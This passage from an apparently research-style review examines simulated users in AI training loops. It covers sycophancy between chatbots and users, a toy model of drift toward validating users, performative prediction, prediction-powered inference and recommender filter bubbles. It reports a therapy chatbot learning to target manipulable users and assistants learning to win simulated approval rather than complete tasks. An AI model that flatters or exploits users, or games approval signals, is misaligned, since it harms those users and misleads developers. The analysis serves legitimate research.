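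Mₜ = d + g Uₜ + h Mₜ₋₁ + error

This cross-lagged regression predicts each party's score from its own previous score and the other party's preceding message. The coefficients c and h measure persistence, and b and g are the cross-lagged paths. If b and g are both positive, more sycophancy on one side is followed by more on the other. The equations also adjust for each participant and for which of the two chatbots was replying.

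| Path | People | Chatting twins |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, model to user (b) | 0.057 | 0.057 |
| Sycophancy, user to model (g) | 0.151 | −0.084 |
| Relationship-seeking, model to user (b) | 0.074 | −0.016, not significant |
| Relationship-seeking, user to model (g) | 0.139 | −0.084 |

Real users and the chatbot reinforced each other's sycophancy. When a real user's message scored one point higher for sycophancy, the chatbot's reply scored 0.151 points higher on average, whereas with simulated twins it scored 0.084 points lower. Huang cites PRISM-X for similar slopes in participants and twins. The slopes were similar for how users' sycophancy responded to the chatbot's, but not for how the chatbot's sycophancy responded to users', or for how users' relationship-seeking responded to the chatbot's.

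The reinforcement among people was statistically significant but weak. If a reply is one point more sycophantic than usual, the equations predict that the user's next message will be 0.057 points higher, which adds 0.151 × 0.057, or less than 0.01 points, to the reply after it. The direct carryover from one reply to the next (h = 0.39) adds far more, but even with it, most of the original increase is gone after one turn, and the estimates imply that the rest fades rather than grows.

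The reason the sign reversed with the twins is unclear. The relationship may not be linear. Human scores are nearly all at the bottom of the scale, where a little warmth from the user may lead the chatbot to be warm in return. The twins' scores are higher, and a message made up mostly of praise gives the chatbot no opinion to agree with. Kirk and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, making the twins less effusive might reproduce the human pattern.

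### What a cross-lagged regression can establish

The method shows which changes tend to come first and whether they help predict what follows, but not whether one causes the other. Rohrer and Murayama (2023), in *These are not the effects you are looking for*, give the example of a party, which can make someone talkative at once and happy for several days afterwards. Talkativeness will then predict the next day's happiness even if it has no effect on it. Similarly, a user who mentions a promotion may write more warmly for a few turns and receive warmer replies without either side's tone influencing the other's.

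Stable differences between people cause a separate problem. Some users are always friendlier than others, and a chatbot may be friendlier to them throughout. Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman (2015), in *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model*, showed that ignoring such differences can lead to wrong conclusions about whether an influence exists, which direction of influence is stronger, and whether the influence is positive or negative. In the simulations of *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice*, the standard model was very likely to produce false effects. PRISM-X avoids the simplest version of this error by giving each participant their own baseline. But its predictors still mix a person's usual score with departures from it, so the adjustment may be incomplete.

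The scoring could also create a link, because GPT-5.4 saw the conversation so far when it scored a message. It might have rated the same reply as more sycophantic after a gushing user message than after a neutral one.

The contrast between people and twins is better supported than any single coefficient. The chatbots, themes, scoring and equations were the same, and the user-to-model difference was large compared with its uncertainty. The simulated conversations therefore work differently from the real ones in some way, whatever the mechanism. A researcher could settle the causal question for the user-to-model path without new participants by taking a recorded conversation, rewriting one user message to be more or less flattering, and generating the chatbot's reply to each version. The model-to-user path would need an experiment with people.

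### An old simulator and a single round

PRISM-X used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so it can't show how well the best current simulator would do. Huang found that newer simulators varied widely in effect match when chatbots disagreed with users. PRISM-X also described each person in only one paragraph, though a more detailed profile might not help much. In *What Would GPT Click* (2026), which compared simulated and real first clicks, more specific personas did not make the simulation significantly more accurate. Park and colleagues' interviews improved predictions of opinions, but nobody has tested twins built from interviews on the PRISM-X task.

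The human data also have limits. Almost half of the participants lived in Britain or the United States, and participants judged each set of chatbots after two minutes. Someone who finds a chatbot's warmth pleasant at first may find it cloying, or come to depend on it, after two months. Participants' behaviour also often differed from their evaluations. The chatbot they wrote to first or most was the one they ranked, rated or bid highest for in only 30–39% of cases, so training on behaviour would give a developer a different signal from training on rankings.

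Kirk and colleagues trained only once, on preference data from 2023, when participants were rating other chatbots. They did not retrain on the new rankings from either people or twins, so PRISM-X tests effect match for a change that real preferences produced, but not trajectory match. If a second round used data from the chatting twins, that data would reflect their stronger taste for sycophancy, their indifference to friendliness and their different conversations.

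## How errors in simulated users grow over repeated training, and what human data can correct

A toy example shows how an error in simulated users can fade, persist or grow as a developer repeatedly retrains a chatbot.

### A threshold for harmful drift

Suppose a chatbot can answer people's personal problems either honestly or by validating whatever they want to do. Users approve of the two kinds of reply at these invented rates:

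| | Honest reply | Validating reply |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 60% | 50% |
| Gameable users | 60% | 90% |

Let g be the share of ratings that come from gameable users. If the chatbot can't tell the two groups apart, it has to treat everyone alike, and validation earns an average approval of:

0.5(1 − g) + 0.9g = 0.5 + 0.4g

Validating everyone gets a higher approval rate than the 60% for honesty only if g, the share of gameable raters, is above 25%. Training for approval therefore leaves the chatbot honest when 20% of raters are gameable, but makes it validate everyone when 30% are.

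A chatbot that can tell gameable users from ordinary ones has no such threshold. It can validate only the gameable users, which raises their approval from 60% to 90% however few of them there are, and still give ordinary users honest replies. The therapy chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained could tell its users apart in this way, and it learned to target 2% of them.

The threshold applies to raters, and real users differ greatly in how often they rate. If gameable users are a share s of all users and rate five times as often as the others, then g = 5s / (1 + 4s), which reaches 25% when s is 6.25%. If 10% of users are gameable, the real chatbot would start validating everyone, but a simulation in which everyone rates equally often would show no drift.

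Errors in the approval rates move the threshold too. Let d be the approval that validation loses among ordinary users and u the approval it gains among gameable ones. The threshold is then:

g* = d / (d + u)

In the example, the threshold is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.30), or 25%. A simulator that inflates every rating equally still gives the right threshold. But if ordinary simulated users rate validation five points too high, d falls from 0.10 to 0.05 and the threshold falls to 14%.

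An error matters more when the population is close to the threshold. Suppose 26% of a service's users are gameable, a simulation puts the figure at 24%, and everyone rates equally often. The simulated chatbot stays honest, but the real one turns to validation. If this drives away 10% of the remaining ordinary users each round and nobody new joins, gameable users make up 50% of the real population after ten rounds, but still 24% of the simulated one. The error has grown from two points to 26. If the real share had been 12% and the simulated one 10%, both chatbots would have stayed honest and the error would have remained at two points.

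### Rare users missing from the simulation

A chatbot that can identify gameable users may learn to exploit even a tiny group, but a simulation can reveal this only if it includes some of them. Suppose one person in 500 has a particular weakness. The chance that a random sample of 500 simulated users includes nobody with it is:

(1 − 1/500)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

A researcher would need about 1,500 simulated users for a 95% chance of including at least one such person, assuming the simulator produces such people as often as they occur in real life. If it produces them a tenth as often, a sample of 500 has a 90% chance of including none.

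Drawing 500 new users in every round helps, because ten rounds then include 5,000 people, almost certainly some with the weakness. However, the chatbot may learn little from talking to about one such person per round. A real service with a million users would have about 2,000 people with the weakness, and they could supply feedback in every round.

### When errors fade and when they grow

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) presents a theory of retraining that helps explain when errors fade. The theory concerns performative predictions, which influence the outcomes they are meant to predict. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the customer more interest, which makes default more likely.

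Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and D(θ) for the distribution of data that people produce while that model is in use. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a data point z. Each round of retraining finds the model with the lowest average loss on the data that the previous model produced:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₜ)

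This is the loop Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, Dₜ) with a particular choice of update. Whether it settles depends on three numbers:

- **Sensitivity (ε)** limits how much the data can change when the model changes: W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖. The distance W₁, called the earth mover's distance, is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other.
- **Smoothness (β)** limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change.
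- **Strong convexity (γ)** sets a minimum curvature for the loss. With more curvature, a change in the data moves the best model less.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that one round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below 1 (ε < γ/β), repeated retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. A model is stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model.

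Suppose an error in the first round moves the model one unit away from where real users would have taken it, and each later round multiplies the gap by a constant factor. After ten more rounds, the gap is 0.11 units if the factor is 0.8 (0.8¹⁰) and 2.59 units if it is 1.1 (1.1¹⁰).

A flawed simulator will usually repeat its error. If it pushes the model one extra unit in the same direction every round, each new gap is the factor times the old gap, plus one:

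| Factor per round | Gap from one early error | Gap from the same error in all ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 4.46 |
| 1.1 | 2.59 | 15.94 |

With a factor of 0.8, the repeated error levels off at 1 / (1 − 0.8), or five units. A simulated loop can therefore stabilize on the wrong model.

In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a model predicts the result of a biased coin, and the prediction shifts the bias. If μ is the coin's original bias and ε is the strength of the prediction's influence, repeated retraining converges to the prediction θ = μ / (1 − ε). If μ is 0.1 and ε is 0.3, θ is 0.143. A simulation that underestimated ε as 0.1 would also converge, but to 0.111.

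Sensitivity is closely related to effect match. If simulated users react too weakly to a new model, for example by never leaving, the simulation can make an unstable loop look stable.

The theorem's assumptions are demanding, and Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to settle if any one of them is missing. In one example, every outcome is 1 if the model's prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise, so the retrained model's prediction alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Other loops that violate the assumptions may still settle, but the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that convergence isn't guaranteed.

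Chatbots don't meet the theory's conditions. The loss of a large neural network isn't strongly convex in its parameters, although *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) extends the framework to some neural networks. The theory also assumes that a model produces the same data whenever a company deploys it, but users who left because of one version may not come back when the company restores the previous one. The theory is therefore more useful for understanding why errors grow than for calculating whether a particular chatbot will be stable.

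A stable model can still be a bad one. In the toy example, a chatbot that validates everyone is stable once it has lost all its ordinary users, because the remaining users approve of validation 90% of the time.

### How training exploits a simulator's flaws

Training adds another problem because it makes high-scoring replies more common, whether they score well because people would like them or because the simulator overrates them.

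Suppose a model can choose among 100 kinds of reply, and real users would approve of each one 60% of the time. A simulator's estimates of these approval rates are correct on average but have independent random errors with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The reply with the highest estimate will appear to have an approval rate of about 72.5%, but real users would still approve of it 60% of the time. This gap arises because choosing the highest estimate favours the replies the simulator overrates most.

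With repeated training, a model can learn to produce such replies well before anyone notices them. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) gives the example of a sycophantic simulated user that agrees with the assistant's mistakes, so the assistant learns to win approval instead of completing the task. The simulated parents in Chen's study had a similar weakness, since they were too receptive to sales pitches.

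*LOGIGEN* (2026) found signs of such exploitation when training agents to carry out tasks for simulated users. The same language model played the user for two agents, with very little randomness in its wording for one and much more for the other. The agent trained with the predictable user kept scoring well in training, but its performance deteriorated when a different model played the user. The agent trained with the more varied user held up better. The experiment shows that the first agent had adapted to a particular simulator, but since no people took part, it doesn't show how well either agent would have served real users.

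### Trained on simulated users, tested on people

Some training on simulated users does help real users. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B to work with people over several turns. It scored each reply by having GPT-4o-mini play the user for the next few turns, then rating the resulting conversation on task success, length and interactivity. In tests with simulated users, the trained assistant scored 18.5% higher on the tasks than the best untrained alternative and 46.3% higher on interactivity, which another language model judged.

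The team then had 201 people write a document with the original Llama, a version instructed to ask questions, or the trained version. Training increased satisfaction by 17.6%, and people spent 10.4% less time than with the original. The benefit therefore carried over to people. However, the human and simulated tests used different measures, so comparing their percentages doesn't show how much of the benefit carried over.

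The simulation was less helpful for judging the version instructed to ask questions. That version produced 12% less text than the original when simulated users wrote documents with it, which suggested that it would save time. But the reported differences imply that people spent about 6% longer with it than with the original. One participant complained that it kept asking the same questions. The measure used in the simulation counted the assistant's words but not the time a person needs to think of an answer.

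Suh and colleagues took the instructions for their basic role-playing simulator from CollabLLM, but the assistant they trained with it did no better with people than it had before training. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell why. Suh and colleagues used a smaller assistant and a different model to simulate the user, and they scored whole conversations, while CollabLLM's scoring covered only the next few turns.

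Their assistant had seemed to improve a lot during training. The next table shows average scores out of 100 from language-model judges, grouped by who played the user in the test.

| Assistant | Role-player as user | Log-trained simulator as user |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 60.9 |
| Trained with the role-player | 88.5 | 72.9 |
| Trained with the log-trained simulator | 88.7 | 82.5 |

Training with the role-player raised the assistant's score by 20 points when tested with the same role-player, by 12 points when tested with the log-trained simulator, and by no measurable amount when tested with people. A developer who tested only with the role-player would have thought the two trained assistants were equally good. Testing with a second simulator can therefore expose some of the problem, if that simulator doesn't share the first one's flaws.

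Suh and colleagues also tried to make the role-player more realistic. They tested the resulting assistants on WildBench, which contains 1,024 tasks from real chatbot conversations, and had other language models judge the replies. The figures are wins against the untrained assistant:

| Simulator used in training | Wins |
|---|---|
| Basic role-player | 55% |
| With real opening messages | 60% |
| With real opening messages and varied personas | 61% |
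| Log-trained simulator, 14 billion parameters | 68% |
| Log-trained simulator, 32 billion parameters | 75% |

Using a larger, newer model didn't make the role-player significantly more useful for training. The log-trained simulator may have had an advantage in this test, because its training data and the WildBench tasks both come from WildChat. The human comparison avoids that problem, but the only role-player it included was the basic one, which invented its own opening messages, while the log-trained simulator started from real ones. Part of the difference people noticed may therefore come from the opening messages rather than from how the simulated users reacted later.

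Neither study used simulated users' own ratings as rewards, and both tested with people only after training finished. The studies show that simulated responses can help train a better assistant, but they don't test whether errors grow over repeated rounds of user feedback.

### Correcting a simulation with a small human sample

Human data can also correct a simulated estimate. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a method, known as PPI, that combines a small human sample with many predictions. Suppose n people rate a reply, and a simulator predicts the rating of each one. Call the real ratings Y and the predictions f. The simulator also predicts the ratings f̃ of N other people whom nobody has asked. The estimated average rating is:

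estimate = mean(f̃) + mean(Y − f)

Suppose 70% of 10,000 simulated users approve of a reply. The simulator predicts that 66% of 200 real people will approve of it, but only 58% do. The predictions are eight points too high, so the corrected estimate is 70 − 8, or 62%.

The method removes the simulator's average bias even if the predictions are poor, but poor predictions add noise. Suppose the predictions vary as much as the real ratings and have a correlation of 0.2 with them. The difference between rating and prediction, Y − f, then has 2 × (1 − 0.2) = 1.6 times the variance of the ratings alone. The researcher would need 60% more people to get the same precision as without the simulator.

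*PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by adding a weight λ:

estimate = mean(Y) + λ[mean(f̃) − mean(f)]

The estimate uses only the human data when λ is 0 and equals the original PPI estimate when λ is 1. PPI++ uses the data to choose the λ that gives the least noisy estimate. If λ is 0.2 in the example, the estimate becomes 58 + 0.2 × (70 − 66), or 58.8%, which is much closer to the human result.

Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, calculate how many people this saves. With the best weight and far more predictions than people, the rule is:

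people needed with the simulator / people needed without it ≈ 1 − ρ²

Here ρ is the correlation between predicted and real ratings. If it is 0.2, the average that Peng and colleagues found for their digital twins, then 1 − ρ² is 0.96, and a study that needed 1,000 people would still need 960. A correlation of 0.5 would cut the human sample by 25%, and halving it would require a correlation of about 0.71.

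In practice, model predictions have also reduced the need for human data only slightly. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that added 100,000 predicted decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The combined data were as informative as at most 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13%. In two social surveys, the gain was at most 14%. Better models could increase these gains, but people change their answers from one occasion to the next, which limits how well any model can predict them.

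For a feedback loop, the change in ratings between two versions matters more than either version's average. If the same people rate both versions, how much a simulator reduces the human data needed depends on how well it predicts each person's change. Chen and colleagues point out that the correlation between predicted and actual changes can be very different from the correlation for either version alone. Simulated twins might correctly predict that one person always gives high ratings and another low ones, but fail to predict which version either prefers. They would then not reduce the human data needed to compare the two versions.

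In the toy example, if 10% of raters are gameable, approval falls from 60% to 54% when the chatbot validates everyone. A researcher needs about 1,065 people for each version of the chatbot to have an 80% chance of detecting this drop at the usual 5% significance level. A simulator with a correlation of 0.2 reduces that to about 1,022.

### How accurate predictions can give a wrong comparison

Many researchers omit the correction. They show that a simulator resembles people in one setting, then treat its answers in another setting as human data. Hullman and colleagues argue that such checks cannot guarantee an unbiased result, because even small errors cause bias if they correlate with what the researcher is comparing.

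In a comparison of two versions, let Z be 0 for the old version and 1 for the new one, and let e be the simulator's error. The bias in the estimated effect is:

bias = Cov(Z, e) / Var(Z)

The error in a simulator's predicted change in approval equals its average error for the new version minus its average error for the old one. Suppose real approval is 60% for the old, honest chatbot and 54% for the new, validating one, but the simulator estimates 56% and 58%. With equal numbers of users for each version, its average error is zero. Yet it predicts a two-point rise in approval instead of the real six-point fall.

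Highly accurate labels can still produce a biased estimate. Hullman and colleagues cite an experiment by Egami and colleagues in which predicted labels were 90% accurate, but an estimate based on them was off by roughly 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. More simulated data would have reduced the random noise but not the bias.

Simulators can also produce effects that don't exist in people. Hullman and colleagues discuss a comparison of language models with 156 published studies. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. A simulated loop with this fault could show users reacting to an update that would make no difference to real users.

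Using simulated answers without correction is safe only if their errors don't affect the quantity of interest. Checking this requires human answers to the same question, and a researcher with enough of them might not need the simulation. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) doesn't assume the errors are harmless. It estimates them from human data, but that estimate applies only to the conditions in which the researcher collected the data.

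### Why human data can go out of date

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) requires the people who supply ratings to come from the same distribution as the people whose ratings the simulator predicts, as *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) also states. In a feedback loop, that distribution changes whenever the model changes.

Suppose today's chatbot, M₀, is honest. Real users approve of it 60% of the time and simulated users 70% of the time, so we subtract 10 points from simulated approval to correct it. The simulation predicts 75% approval for a later version, M₅, that validates everyone. Subtracting the same 10 points gives 65%, which looks like a five-point improvement over M₀. But if 10% of raters are gameable, real approval of M₅ is 54%, six points lower than M₀'s.

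A larger sample of people using M₀ would not correct the forecast, because no user of M₀ has received validation and their data therefore can't show how people respond to it. The larger sample would only measure the ten-point correction more precisely and narrow the confidence interval around the wrong forecast.

Researchers can correct for some changes in who uses the service. For example, if older users become more common, researchers can give more weight to the older people in the original sample. This works only if the older users who join later respond like those already in the sample. Weighting also can't show how people would respond to a kind of reply that no one in the sample has seen.

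Suh and colleagues suggest two ways to limit the problem when training an assistant. A developer can start each simulated conversation partway through a real one and simulate only a few more turns, so that errors have less time to accumulate. But the assistant may then fail to learn tactics whose benefits come later, such as asking a clarifying question early. Alternatively, the developer can release the improved assistant, collect new human conversations and retrain the simulator on them. This keeps the simulator up to date but brings back some of the cost that simulation was supposed to avoid.

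*Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) develops confidence intervals for repeatedly retrained models and extends PPI to populations that react to the model. In its setting, each update uses data from the population as changed by the current model, so the method helps to analyse new data from each round but still requires collecting them.

A developer could give each new version of the model to a small random group of users, correct the simulation with their ratings, and forecast only the next round or two of training. This is reasonable for a change in tone or length. But if the new version may have learned to manipulate people, the test exposes real users to the harm the simulation was meant to prevent.

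## Recommender feedback loops in simulation and in the field

Several teams have changed what real people see in their feeds and measured the results, so recommenders are a good place to compare simulated drift with what happens to people. The comparison is fair only if the field experiment includes retraining the recommender.

### Training once and training repeatedly

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users with hand-written rules. Ten new items appear at each step, and every user picks exactly one item that they haven't had before. They pick the item with the highest value of:

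P × n^(−0.8)

Here P is how much the user expects to like the item, and n is its position in the recommended list. An item in tenth place has a weight of 0.16, so a user picks it over the top item only if they expect to like it more than six times as much. Users' tastes never change, so the recommender influences their choices only through the order of the list.

The researchers compared two schedules. In one, the recommender trained once, after 50 steps, and stayed fixed for another 50. In the other, it first trained after ten steps and then retrained at every step for the remaining 90. To measure how alike users became, the researchers paired each user with a similar one and calculated the Jaccard index of the items they had picked:

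J = number of items both users picked / number of items either user picked

If two users each pick ten items and five are the same, their index is 5/15, or 0.33. People with similar tastes should pick some of the same items, so the researchers subtracted the overlap that would occur under an ideal recommender with access to everyone's true tastes.

After a single round of training, users became slightly more alike than they did under the ideal recommender, but the difference soon faded. With repeated retraining, the difference kept growing under every recommender except one that recommended at random, and users' enjoyment did not increase to match. If real recommenders behave like this, an experiment that exposes people to a fixed recommender will miss most of the effect.

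### How one line of code reversed a result

Winecoff, Sun and colleagues report in *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) that they needed months to reproduce this simulation, even though the original paper described it in detail. The replication averages 400 trials of each recommender instead of the original ten, and appears in *T-RECS* (2021), which presents a tool for simulating recommenders.

Chaney and colleagues had paired each user with the one the recommender considered most similar, so the pairs changed as the recommender retrained. Winecoff and colleagues at first assumed the pairs were based on users' true tastes, which stay the same. The two versions differed by one line of code but produced very different results. With pairs based on true tastes, two common types of recommender made users less alike than the ideal recommender did.

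A likely reason is that a recommender shows similar lists to users it rates as similar, so pairing users by its similarity estimates selects pairs whose choices are likely to overlap. Chaney and colleagues also paired users at random and again found that every recommender except the random one made them more alike than the ideal recommender did, so the original finding isn't an artefact of the pairing. But users can become more alike in several ways, and a recommender can cause one without the others.

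Winecoff and colleagues examined four simulations of filter bubbles, in which a person's feed narrows to what they already like. The cause was the recommender in two simulations and users' own preferences in the other two. The simulations also used different measures, such as how much one person's choices narrow over time or how much different people's choices overlap. In the simulation by Aridor and colleagues, recommendations kept each person's choices from narrowing but made different people's choices more alike. A forecast of narrowing therefore has to specify what narrows and what it is compared with.

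### Language models as film viewers

*On Generative Agents in Recommendation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) replaced the hand-written rules with GPT-3.5. Its simulator, Agent4Rec, has 1,000 simulated users for each of its film, book and video game catalogues. Each user is based on a real person's ratings. The researchers calculate how many items the person rated, how far those ratings differ from the average, and how many genres they cover. ChatGPT then summarises the person's tastes from 25 of the rated items.

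Each simulated user in Agent4Rec sees one page of recommendations at a time, decides what to watch, and rates it. It also keeps a record of its satisfaction and tiredness, which influence whether it looks at another page or leaves. Many simulations don't let users leave, though Agent4Rec's users may do so for the wrong reasons. *SimUSER* (Bougie and Watanabe, 2025), which presents a rival simulator, reports that Agent4Rec's users tended to leave early and rated similar items inconsistently.

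Zhang and colleagues report that Agent4Rec reproduced a filter bubble. *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (2025) considers this and a similar earlier attempt limited in depth. The result is also harder to interpret because Zhang and colleagues removed any item whose genre GPT-3.5 got wrong, to stop the model from inventing facts about items. A language model is most likely to get obscure films wrong, so the catalogue may have lost some of the niche films whose disappearance from people's feeds would be a sign of a filter bubble.

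### RecLoop's fifteen rounds

RecLoop, by Yang and colleagues, is a much larger test of repeated retraining. It uses two sets of Amazon review data, one covering 4,905 customers and 2,420 office products, and the other covering 19,412 customers and 11,924 toys and games. In each of the 15 rounds, every customer sees five products, and the language model Qwen3-8B chooses for the customer.

The paper describes each customer as choosing one product per round, although the printed prompt also lets them choose nothing. Customers can't leave the shop, search for a product, or buy one the recommender didn't show. The same small model makes every choice with its randomness turned off, so customers with similar profiles will tend to choose the same product from the same list. This could make the simulated customers converge faster than real ones would.

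Two of the four recommenders, SASRec and Mamba4Rec, score each product separately. The other two, TIGER and OneRec, are generative and write a short code for each product they recommend. The first symbol selects a broad region of the catalogue, and the later symbols narrow it down.

| | SASRec | Mamba4Rec | TIGER | OneRec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap between customers' lists, office products, round 15 | 0.223 | 0.138 | 0.108 | 0.064 |
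| Overlap between customers' lists, toys, round 15 | 0.050 | 0.037 | 0.014 | 0.057 |
| Concentration of exposure, toys, round 1 | 0.598 | 0.569 | 0.933 | 0.903 |
| Concentration of exposure, toys, round 15 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.970 | 0.916 |

Overlap is the average Jaccard index of two customers' lists. Two lists of five that share two products score 0.25, so by the end, SASRec's lists for two office customers shared almost two products on average. Concentration is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every product appears equally often and close to 1 if a few products get nearly all the exposure.

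Yang and colleagues conclude that generative recommenders are generally less prone to narrowing. Their results for office products support this, but their results for toys are mixed. With toys, OneRec ended with the most overlap of the four recommenders, and both generative recommenders concentrated exposure more than Mamba4Rec did from the first round to the last. As in the earlier simulations, the ranking depends on the measure. The more consistent prediction is that exposure becomes more concentrated over time, which happened with all four recommenders on both sets of products.

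The product codes also show narrowing that a customer might not notice. When TIGER recommended office products, the ten most common first symbols accounted for 27.0% of its recommendations in the first round and 86.6% in the last. The variety of the final symbols, measured by their entropy, fell by only 13.4%. Customers still saw different products, but from fewer parts of the catalogue. Model size also made a difference on toys, where the largest version of OneRec still used 129 first symbols in round 15 and the smallest used only 63.

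Yang and colleagues did not calibrate the simulated customers against real ones, and they ran each configuration only once. They therefore warn against treating the results as estimates of how severe narrowing is on real services, and offer them as comparisons of recommenders under identical conditions. Those comparisons still depend on the simulator, because TIGER's standard codes come from product titles and descriptions, which the simulated customers also read. Their choices may therefore suit TIGER better or worse than real customers' choices would. Without repeated runs, it is also unclear which of the smaller differences are due to chance.

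Training a simulator on real choices could reduce the first problem. *Mirroring Users* reports that a small Llama model predicted real people's choices much better after training on about a thousand recorded ones, although larger models without this training still did better on news. But most public data sets record only what a person chose, not the other items on the screen, so the researchers had to fill those in, partly at random. Success on the resulting lists is weaker evidence that a simulator can predict choices from a real feed, where the recommender has selected every item to appeal to that person.

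### When individual and collective diversity diverge

RecLoop's customers depend entirely on the recommender. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* varies this dependence through an adoption rate, the probability that a user picks from the recommended list instead of choosing independently. Its users follow hand-written rules based on the purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 people on the music site Last.fm. The study ran eight recommenders for 24 simulated months, with adoption rates from 0% to 100% and five runs of each combination.

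The paradox in the title is that recommendations can make each person's consumption more diverse while making everyone's combined consumption less so. The study measures both with the Gini coefficient. If w₁ to w_d are the amounts consumed of d items and w̄ is their average, then:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ | wᵢ − wⱼ | / (2d² w̄)

Suppose a shop has four customers. Each buys nine units of a favourite product, different for each customer, and one unit of coffee. A recommender then leads each customer to buy five units of their favourite and five of coffee.

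| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Each customer's purchases | 9 favourite, 1 coffee | 5 favourite, 5 coffee |
| Individual Gini | 0.4 | 0 |
| The shop's total sales | 9, 9, 9, 9 and 4 coffee | 5, 5, 5, 5 and 20 coffee |
| Collective Gini | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Each customer's purchases have become more even, but the shop's sales have become more concentrated on coffee. The individual measure reflects only how evenly each person divides their consumption among the items they use, so someone who bought only coffee would also score 0.

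In the simulation, higher adoption generally made total sales on Amazon more concentrated. With the SpectralCF recommender, the collective Gini rose from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. Individual purchases became slightly more even under several recommenders. On Last.fm, higher adoption made individual listening much more even but changed the collective Gini little. Some of that evenness came from people dividing their listening more evenly among artists they already played, rather than discovering new ones.

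When the study followed users over time, however, individual consumption became less even month after month at any fixed adoption rate. The researchers conclude that the feedback loop steadily erodes diversity, and that individual diversity appears to increase only because the comparison is limited to the end points.

The simulation gives only partial support for blaming the recommender. The paper reports the decline at every adoption rate, including zero, where nobody follows a recommendation. Users who choose independently draw 40% of their options from their own past favourites and another 40% from bestsellers, so their habits reinforce themselves. Comparing users with and without recommendations at the same point in time isolates the effect of the recommendations, which mostly made individual consumption more even. Likewise, if users' tastes narrow over two years on a real service, a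 researcher needs a control group to tell whether the recommender was responsible.

### Experiments on political feeds

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes four experiments that used control groups to test whether recommendations polarise people. Two of the researchers, Chaney and Stewart, had also worked on the 2017 simulation. The team built a website resembling YouTube and filled it with recommendations collected from the real service. Across the four experiments, 8,883 people watched videos there about gun control or the minimum wage.

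In three of the experiments, participants chose their next video from four recommendations, up to five times. For one group, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched, while the other group's were split evenly between the two sides. The fourth experiment showed people a fixed sequence of videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. Sessions lasted 15 to 30 minutes, with an average of 23, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*.

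The slanted recommendations changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed, but did not detectably polarise their attitudes. Liu and colleagues stress that long exposure could still have an effect, and that any exposure could affect a small group of vulnerable people. The recommendations came from a network fixed in advance, so the experiment tested exposure to an algorithm that was never retrained.

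The lack of an effect on attitudes is also weak evidence about whether a loop would drift. A recommender trains on clicks and viewing time, so it can drift when people's behaviour changes even if their opinions don't. The experiment recorded more than 31,000 decisions to watch, like, dislike or save a video. Researchers could use these decisions to test a simulator for effect match, by giving simulated users the same slanted and balanced recommendations and checking whether their choices change as much as people's did.

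Live services also adjust recommendations to each person's latest behaviour, which creates a personal loop even between rounds of retraining. Liu and colleagues describe a study by Hosseinmardi and colleagues that gave automated YouTube accounts the viewing histories of real users. When accounts with an extremist history switched to moderate videos, the recommendations soon stopped reflecting that history. The study reverses RecLoop's setup by pairing a real recommender with simulated users. It suggests that users can easily escape a personal loop by changing what they watch, but the accounts followed fixed rules, so recommendations couldn't draw them back to extremist videos.

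Experiments around the 2020 American election changed the feeds of real Facebook and Instagram users. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but the change had no significant effect on polarisation or political knowledge. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) cut content from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users and found no measurable effect on any of eight sets of attitudes.

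Both experiments changed the feed for a small share of users while everyone else kept the usual one. They therefore measured the effect of seeing a different feed, over a few months at most. Neither tested how Facebook's ranking model would change after training on a population with a different feed.

Experiments on X have found effects on attitudes. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days. This changed how warmly participants felt towards the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale. The extension applied the same rule throughout, so this experiment also tested the effect of exposure.

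Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Turning the algorithm on moved users' views on several issues in a conservative direction, but turning it off did not move them back. The researchers suggest that the algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and that users kept following them after it was turned off.

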